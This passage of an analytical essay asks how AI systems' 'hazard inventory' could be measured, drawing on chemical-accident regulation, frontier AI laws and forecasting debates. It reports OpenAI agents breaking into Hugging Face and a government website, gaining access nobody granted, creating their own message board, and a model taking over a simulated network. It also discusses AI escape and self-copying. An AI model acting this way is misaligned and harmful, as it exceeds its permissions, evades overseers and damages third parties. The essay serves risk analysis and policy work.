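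3. The worst case gets worse as the quantity grows.
4. The owner can reduce it.

Tonnage is an imperfect measure of a chemical site's hazard inventory. The records were wrong at Dakar and possibly at Beirut, and quantities of different chemicals can be added together only after weighting, as under the Seveso thresholds. Ten times as much propane makes a blast that reaches only about twice as far. A measure of an AI system's hazard inventory could have similar flaws and still be worth using.

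### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It does well on the first test, because a developer has to plan it before training starts. Training with 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips about a month if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

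- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including the model's autonomy, its adaptability and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
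- the number of registered end-users

The annex includes several of the other candidates for an AI inventory, but no formula for combining them.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times as high. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

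New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amended act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers removed "distilled" models, small models trained to imitate larger ones, from the act. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

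Evidence from Anthropic suggests that these compute thresholds are a poor guide to danger. In December, its chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A forum post notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), and a reply to it points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded the threshold. Even so, a law that relied on 10^26 alone would have missed some of the world's most capable models. The European threshold probably covers more of them, but Anthropic also said that many used considerably less than 10^26, without saying how much less.

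A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous today as it was in 1915, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. If each year's methods needed a third of the previous year's computation, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 10^25 in two years, and legislators would have to cut the threshold ninefold to keep covering it.

Anthropic has proposed a lower training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. It quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because of the 10^26 threshold. The investor David Sacks objects that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which uses the lower threshold, would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety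 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If compute is only loosely related to danger, both complaints can be right, because any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Training compute also fails the other two tests. Nobody knows how to compare the danger of two models, each trained with 10^25 operations, to that of one model trained with 2 × 10^25. After training, the developer can delete the model but cannot lower its training compute, which is the same whether one copy is running or a million.

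### How the laws define a catastrophe

In California, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
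- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The version signed in December 2025 had set the figure at 100 deaths or the same $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill has the same figures as California's law. The EU defines systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

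California's definition probably leaves out many ordinary accidents. Suppose an AI controller at a chemical plant misreads its sensors and vents chlorine over a city, killing 500 people. The deaths would far exceed the definition's threshold, but the accident might not count as a catastrophic risk, because the controller did not evade anyone's control or help anyone build a weapon, and an unintentional error is not murder.

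The definitions also affect which incidents a company must report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so lowering the compute threshold, which McCandlish blames, might not have been enough to make the break-in reportable.

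California may soon change these rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor told state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result. These factors all concern the first test, and the law does not list how closely a threshold tracks the harm a model could do.

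### Copies and users

A model does nothing until someone runs it, so the computing power used to run it may be a better measure than the computing power used to train it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log how many chip-hours each job uses, for which model and for what purpose, and that auditors check the logs. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Their aim is to slow AI research, but the same logs could show roughly how many copies of a model were running. The logs would not cover people who download a model and run it on their own machines.

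Running compute can be summed across data centres, and an operator can reduce it by switching copies off. When all the copies share a fault, more running compute also means a more severe worst case, because a thousand faulty driverless taxis can hit more people than ten can. The relationship is much weaker when one copy is enough to cause the worst case. GPT-6.2 Astra used so little compute to take over the simulated company network that only a very strict limit on running compute would prevent such attacks.

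The number of users is closer to a measure of the exposed population than of inventory. An operator can usually count accounts in advance and can reduce the number by releasing a model to fewer people. However, the people harmed may not be users. For example, Hugging Face was not a user of the agents that broke into its servers. A smaller problem is that totals for several services count some people more than once.

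### Permissions, money and machines

An agent's permissions are the files, accounts and tools that its operator lets it use. They matter because an ordinary mistake can do serious damage when it happens somewhere important. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need great skill at hiding its actions to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) replies that neither the CrowdStrike nor the Knight Capital accident involved any hidden action. In both, a faulty change reached a powerful part of the system, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

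Permissions pass the first test if an inspector can print a list of them. The operator can shorten that list quickly and cheaply. But the list is incomplete if an agent finds access that nobody gave it, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

Amounts of money can be added together, but the hazards of separate permissions often can't, because one permission can make another far more dangerous. An agent that can read customers' medical records but can't send anything out cannot publish them, and neither can an agent that can send email but can't access the records. An agent with both permissions could send the records to anyone. A simple count of permissions would not reflect this added danger.

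The physical stocks and machines that a system can control are the best candidate where they apply. If a system can open valves on tanks holding 40 tonnes of chlorine, its chlorine inventory is 40 tonnes, and every test gives the same result as it would for the tanks themselves. An inspector can add up the stocks at every plant that uses the same controller. The measure works only if the list of machines is complete, and it leaves out financial and digital harm.

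### Dangerous capabilities and unaided spread

Developers also test what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures the model's contribution. Some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, much as a regulator lists dangerous chemicals.

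Capability should be closely related to the worst case, since a model that cannot help with an attack adds little to the danger. But capability is hard to measure, because a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find the right instructions or tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the capabilities useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

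Capability scores also have no unit like the tonne. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale exists on which one more point always means the same improvement. A rise from 40% to 50% on a test may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than one from 80% to 90%. Scores cannot be added either, because two models that each score 40% do not make one that scores 80%.

Pretraining loss looks more like a physical measurement. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross them only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models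 with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

When a model can spread unaided, the number of copies released limits the eventual total only if each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, as in an epidemic. Laboratory replication tests can show whether a model can copy itself, but the average also depends on how many devices are vulnerable and how fast their owners respond. Owners can lower the average by fixing devices and removing copies sooner, without changing the model.

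| Candidate | Measurable in advance | Adds up | Tracks the worst case | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, by the developer | No | Loosely | Only before training |
| Running compute and copies | Yes, except for downloaded models | Yes | When copies share a fault | Yes |
| Users reached | Mostly | Roughly | Only for harm to users | Yes |
| Permissions, credentials and money | Only what the operator granted | Money does, permissions don't | Closely | Yes |
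| Physical stocks and machines | Yes, if the list is complete | Yes, by type | Closely, for physical harm | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | Partly | No | Closely, but with no unit | Partly, through safeguards |
| Unaided spread | Partly | No | Sharply, above one new copy per copy | Yes, by protecting devices |

Physical stocks are the best measure of an AI system's hazard inventory, followed by permissions and money. Permissions and money depend on how a model is deployed, while the American laws start from how it was trained.

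### Energy level and knowledge gap

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) is an early attempt to apply ideas about industrial hazards to AI. It proposes rating each thing an AI system can affect on two properties. The first, energy level, is the energy available to the system or produced by it. This is low for computers and household appliances, medium for transport and small factories, and high for nuclear plants and some chemical plants. The second, the knowledge gap, is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. This gap is small for a mature technology and large for a new one that companies rush into service.

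The ratings give an expected level of damage and the most distant group of people it could harm:

| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High damage, bystanders | High damage, bystanders | Catastrophic damage, future generations |
| Medium | Medium damage, bystanders | Medium damage, bystanders | High damage, future generations |
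| Low | Low damage, staff and users | Low damage, staff and users | Medium damage, future generations |

Energy sets the basic level of damage, much as inventory does for a chemical plant. A high knowledge gap raises the damage by one level and extends it to future generations, while a medium gap has the same effect as a low one.

This measure works reasonably well for an AI system that controls a furnace or a reactor, but badly for software that acts on other software, because every computer counts as low-energy, whether it holds holiday photos or a bank's accounts. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that the harm AI could do was "limited to power that we put directly in their control." That was a fair description in 2021, but it does not fit the Hugging Face incident.

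They also propose estimating the maximum damage for each target by imagining that a malicious person controls the AI and is trying to do as much harm as they can, since an accident should nearly always do less. They admit that this is hard to estimate. For an AI system that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, one analyst might expect a lost day of production because there is a backup. Another might allow for the backup failing too and expect the loss of the core. A third might also allow for the containment failing and expect harm to millions of people.

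Even a simple machine can cause more harm than its estimated maximum. Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at about $200, from knocking over furniture or driving itself down the stairs. Before they published, a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

### Two deployments of one model

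Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. One company offers it as a chat service that can only write replies. Another uses it as an agent that pays bills and manages the company's computers. All the figures below are invented.

| Measure | Chat service | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Copies running | 20,000 | 10 |
| Users | 10 million | 40 |
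| Money it can spend | None | $30 million |
| Computers it can change | None | 8,000 |
| Energy level | Low | Low |
| Knowledge gap | High | High |

The European presumption applies to the model and therefore to both the chat service and the agent, while California's threshold covers neither. Williams and Yampolskiy's table puts both in the same cell. The chat service looks more dangerous when measured by copies and users, and the agent looks more dangerous when measured by money and machines.

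Suppose an update makes the chat service recommend a dangerous dose of a common medicine. If one in a thousand of its 10 million users asks about that medicine before the company fixes the fault, 10,000 people get the wrong answer. If one in a thousand of those people takes the dose and dies, the toll is ten. The maximum for the service is millions of deaths, but the toll in this example is far lower because most users never ask the question and those who do can check the advice.

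The agent could empty the company's account even if it never gives anyone medical advice. If it can make one payment a minute of up to $50,000, it could spend $30 million in 600 payments, or ten hours. If the bank enforced a limit of $200,000 a day and someone checked the account daily, the loss would be around $200,000, about 1/150 as much, with no change to the model. The agent could also wipe all 8,000 computers. At $500 each, repairs would cost $4 million, and the lost data could cost far more.

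Users and dollars have no common unit, so a single inventory figure cannot cover both deployments. Chemical regulators have a similar problem with poisons and explosives, so they set separate thresholds. An AI regulator could likewise set one threshold for the number of people who rely on a system's answers and others for the money and machines it controls.

### Why the surroundings matter

The main objection to all these measures is that the harm an AI system could do depends as much on its surroundings as on the system itself. If the agent's 8,000 computers belong to a clothing retailer, wiping them might close its shops for a week. If they belong to a group of hospitals, patients could die. The model, permissions and number of machines are the same in both cases.

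Google DeepMind wrote that its safety argument covered "internal deployment", but reviewers of the argument could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail. They concluded that nobody could judge whether the evidence was strong enough without knowing where the model would run.

Chemical inventories have the same flaw, though, as the growth of the settlements around the Bhopal plant showed. Regulators still find tonnage useful because it helps them identify sites that need further assessment, such as a worst-case estimate in the United States.

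An AI regulator could copy that approach by requiring any company whose agents control more than a set amount of money or number of machines to estimate the worst harm those agents could do where they are deployed. This would be much better than relying on training compute, and it would be practical for a system with a fixed list of connections.

Such a count is harder to make for an agent on an open network. A count of the homes around a tank will still be roughly right next month, but the systems an agent can reach may be on another continent, and the list can change within hours if, for example, someone leaves a password in a shared file.

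## Whether industrial accidents can still inform AI forecasts

A forecaster who can't count what an AI agent might reach has to rely on past accidents. Premise 4 is that accidents whose severity has a limit cannot show how severe accidents without one may be. Even if that is true, past accidents are still evidence of why accidents happen and how often.

### Causes, frequency and size

The causes of accidents depend least on a physical limit on severity. At Bhopal the refrigeration was off, and at Knight Capital nobody acted on 97 warning emails. Neither failure required a large inventory. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that blames the Fukushima disaster partly on "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. The paper warns that AI companies could repeat this when they use their most advanced models internally, where regulators can't see them.

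The break-in at Hugging Face had some of the same causes as industrial accidents. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) want investigators to examine the design environment and management's decisions instead of blaming "rogue" agents. OpenAI's own analysis discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" and how far its safeguards covered internal tests. But the agents also set up their own message board, which equipment in a chemical plant has never done, so a list of causes taken from industry would be incomplete.

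Hazard inventory affects accident frequency only indirectly. A bigger tank doesn't make a valve stick more often, but regulators impose stricter rules on sites with more hazardous material. A company that thinks of its agent as office software may take less care than a chemical plant operator, so industrial accident rates could underestimate AI accident rates. AI also lacks an obvious unit for calculating these rates. Marshall could divide chlorine deaths by 1,000 installations, but an AI company could divide its incidents by agents, hours or tasks and get very different results.

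Premise 4 is strongest for size, but even there it is too broad. Most industrial accidents killed far fewer people than their ceilings allowed, so the ceilings barely affected the record. Bhopal would have killed about as many people if the city had extended another 50 miles away from the plant. The record therefore shows how severe gas leaks would be with a much higher ceiling. It doesn't show what happens when the system that fails can copy itself or search for another way out, just as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk doesn't show how far an escaped influenza virus can spread.

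### Many reference classes for one accident

The reference class problem is that the probability of an event can depend on how someone classifies it. For example, a driver may be 20 years old, live in a small town and own a sports car, and each of those traits puts the driver in a group with its own accident rate. All the rates can be correct, but they don't show which group an insurer should use.

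The reference class problem is usually seen as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that it also affects versions of the other main theories, including the view that probability is a personal degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it by calling a probability a judgement.

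Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, shows how much the choice matters for AI. He collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. These are some of his results for a period of fifty years:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out when a more capable species arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
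| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Incidents with AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other feared causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Even a single class can give very different answers. No invention has caused human extinction, so the second row depends on a statistical convention that adds one imaginary invention and half an extinction to the record. For *n* inventions, the estimated risk per invention is:

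risk = 0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Counting seven inventions gives an estimated risk of about 6%, and counting 81 gives about 0.6%. A forecaster who groups the same inventions into a few broad categories will therefore estimate a higher risk than one who counts them individually.

For the third row, Freitas-Groff extrapolated from the record of serious AI incidents to eight billion deaths, and he calls the fit poor. Premise 4 is a reason to be wary of this kind of extrapolation.

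Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other with its own preferred reference class. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That is useful, but the exercise doesn't show which comparison is right.

### A plant controller and an open agent

An accident caused by an AI controller at a chemical plant could count as a chemical release, a software failure or an AI incident, and a forecaster can use a different class for each question. If the controller is connected only to the plant's valves, chemical releases are the best class for estimating severity, because the plant's chemical inventory still limits the harm and the gas spreads in the same way whether a person or the AI opened the valve. Software failures such as Knight's may be a better guide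 to the causes.

An agent on the open internet is harder to classify. It shares features with a computer worm, a careless employee and a burglar, whose worst cases are very different. Booth writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. To choose a class, a forecaster needs to know what would stop the harm, which can't be learned from accident data alone.

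### The case for treating AI accidents as normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think familiar methods can manage AI accidents, including circuit breakers, systems that fail safely, minimal permissions and reversible actions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they give the main responsibility to the companies that develop and deploy AI, with regulation where market incentives fall short. They point out that Uber's self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, did not survive as part of the company.

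They compare AI accidents to accidents in nuclear power, where the harm from poor safety is mostly local. A country that regulates badly suffers the consequences itself, so it has a reason to improve. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers and an Australian government website, so the harm was not local even in these fairly minor cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data, or one that escapes from an obscure company and copies itself. A ceiling on severity is most likely to be missing in these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the second case as misalignment (AI acting against its developer's or user's intent), and they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative.

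One argument is that a system must prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good argument that accidents will be less frequent, since early trials would catch many faults, but it is weaker on severity because trials with little at stake produce only small accidents. The Hugging Face incident also happened during testing, before most of the proposed safeguards would apply.

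Proponents of viewing AI as normal technology make their best argument about severity in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system. A model cannot add chlorine to a tank by improving its own design. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge, while discussing how to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They conclude that governments should strengthen likely targets such as hospitals and power grids. Doing so would reduce the severity of an accident whether or not anything in the AI system itself limited the harm it could cause.

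### The case that past accidents understate the worst case

Freitas-Groff suggests that accidental disasters may understate the danger, because an AI that acts as an agent is likely to do more damage than something that goes wrong by chance. He also notes that the threat from AI may be more speculative than the others in that class, which is a reason to lower the estimate.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander replies to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly transforms the world. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that calculations of what it can't do no longer matter. That would make any list of what an agent can reach outdated, but it would not raise the limit on how severe an accident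 at any single plant could be.

The two sides agree about premise 4 more than this dispute suggests. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject past accidents with mass deaths as a basis for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. They conclude that nobody should base policy on estimates of that risk, while Freitas-Groff tries several reference classes and reports the range of results.

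### Evidence that would change their minds

Both groups signed a joint statement in 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as people can. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself in a loop. The *AI 2027* team accepts that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and its members' median dates for that range from 2030 to 2035. If 2035 passes with no loop of self-improvement, their central prediction will have failed.

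Narayanan and Kapoor are looking for early signs of such a loop. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote in the first tests.

All of this evidence concerns capability, which is only indirectly related to an accident's death toll. A more direct test would record how far the harm from each AI accident spreads. A single failure that killed people at several unconnected sites would be strong evidence against the view that AI accidents are mostly local. Ten years of widespread use with only small, local accidents would support that view, though only weakly for the rarest accidents.

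### A forecast that allows for both tails

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a system has a low ceiling can use a mixture, a weighted average of one forecast that assumes a low ceiling and one that doesn't. This suits a dispute in which one side may be completely wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

The two example tails for accidents that kill at least 10 people had cutoffs at 10,000 and 100 million deaths, with means of 163 and 2,914. If *w* is the weight on the higher cutoff:

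expected deaths per accident = (1 − *w*) × 163 + *w* × 2,914

With a weight of 5%, this is 155 + 146, or about 301.

| Weight on the higher cutoff | Expected deaths per accident | Share from the higher-cutoff forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 163 | 0% |
| 1% | 191 | 15% |
| 5% | 301 | 48% |
| 10% | 438 | 67% |
| 20% | 713 | 82% |

The median accident would still kill about 27 people. Only about one accident in 2,500 would kill more than 10,000 people, but those accidents would account for nearly half of the expected deaths.

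Averaging the cutoffs instead of the forecasts would be a mistake. It would give a single cutoff of about 5 million, which the forecaster never thought likely, and a mean of roughly 1,170 deaths.

### Where the 5% could come from

The rule for inventions that have never caused extinction would give a weight of 5% if a forecaster listed nine technologies that people had feared could kill millions in one accident, and all nine had turned out to have low ceilings. With 49 such technologies, the weight would be 1%. The weight depends on who writes the list, which is the reference class problem again.

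Experts don't agree either. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 tournament in which AI experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for people with a strong forecasting record. The AI experts' 75th percentile estimate was at least 100 times the forecasters' 25th percentile estimate. The tournament question wasn't about the maximum severity of an AI accident, but there is little reason to expect closer agreement on that.

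Past accuracy doesn't help much in judging forecasts of such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that forecasters must allow for errors in their own risk assessments, especially for unlikely disasters. They reply that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so any allowance is a guess. They are right, but an allowance of zero is also a guess unless someone can show that the system can do only limited harm. An inspector might be able to show that for the plant controller by checking its connections. Nobody could show it for an open agent, and an allowance of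 5% would be only a judgement that its owner should explain.

Even an explained weight may have too much influence. Here a 5% weight almost doubles the expected toll, and moving the higher cutoff from 100 million deaths to 8 billion would raise the result from 301 to about 700. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, because a high average can hide that the risk is probably low.

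For this reason a forecaster should report the median and the whole table as well as the mean. Often the exact weight won't matter. If a safety measure is worth its cost only when expected deaths per accident exceed 200, any weight above about 1.3% justifies it, so someone who would choose 3% and someone who would choose 20% can agree to adopt it.

Experience could also change the weight. If 100 accidents each killed at least 10 people but none killed more than 10,000, a 5% weight would fall to about 2.3% and the expected toll to about 227. The accidents would have to involve comparable AI systems, because more refinery fires would provide little evidence about an open agent. OpenAI's 19 disclosed incidents don't count towards the 100, since none is known to have killed anyone.
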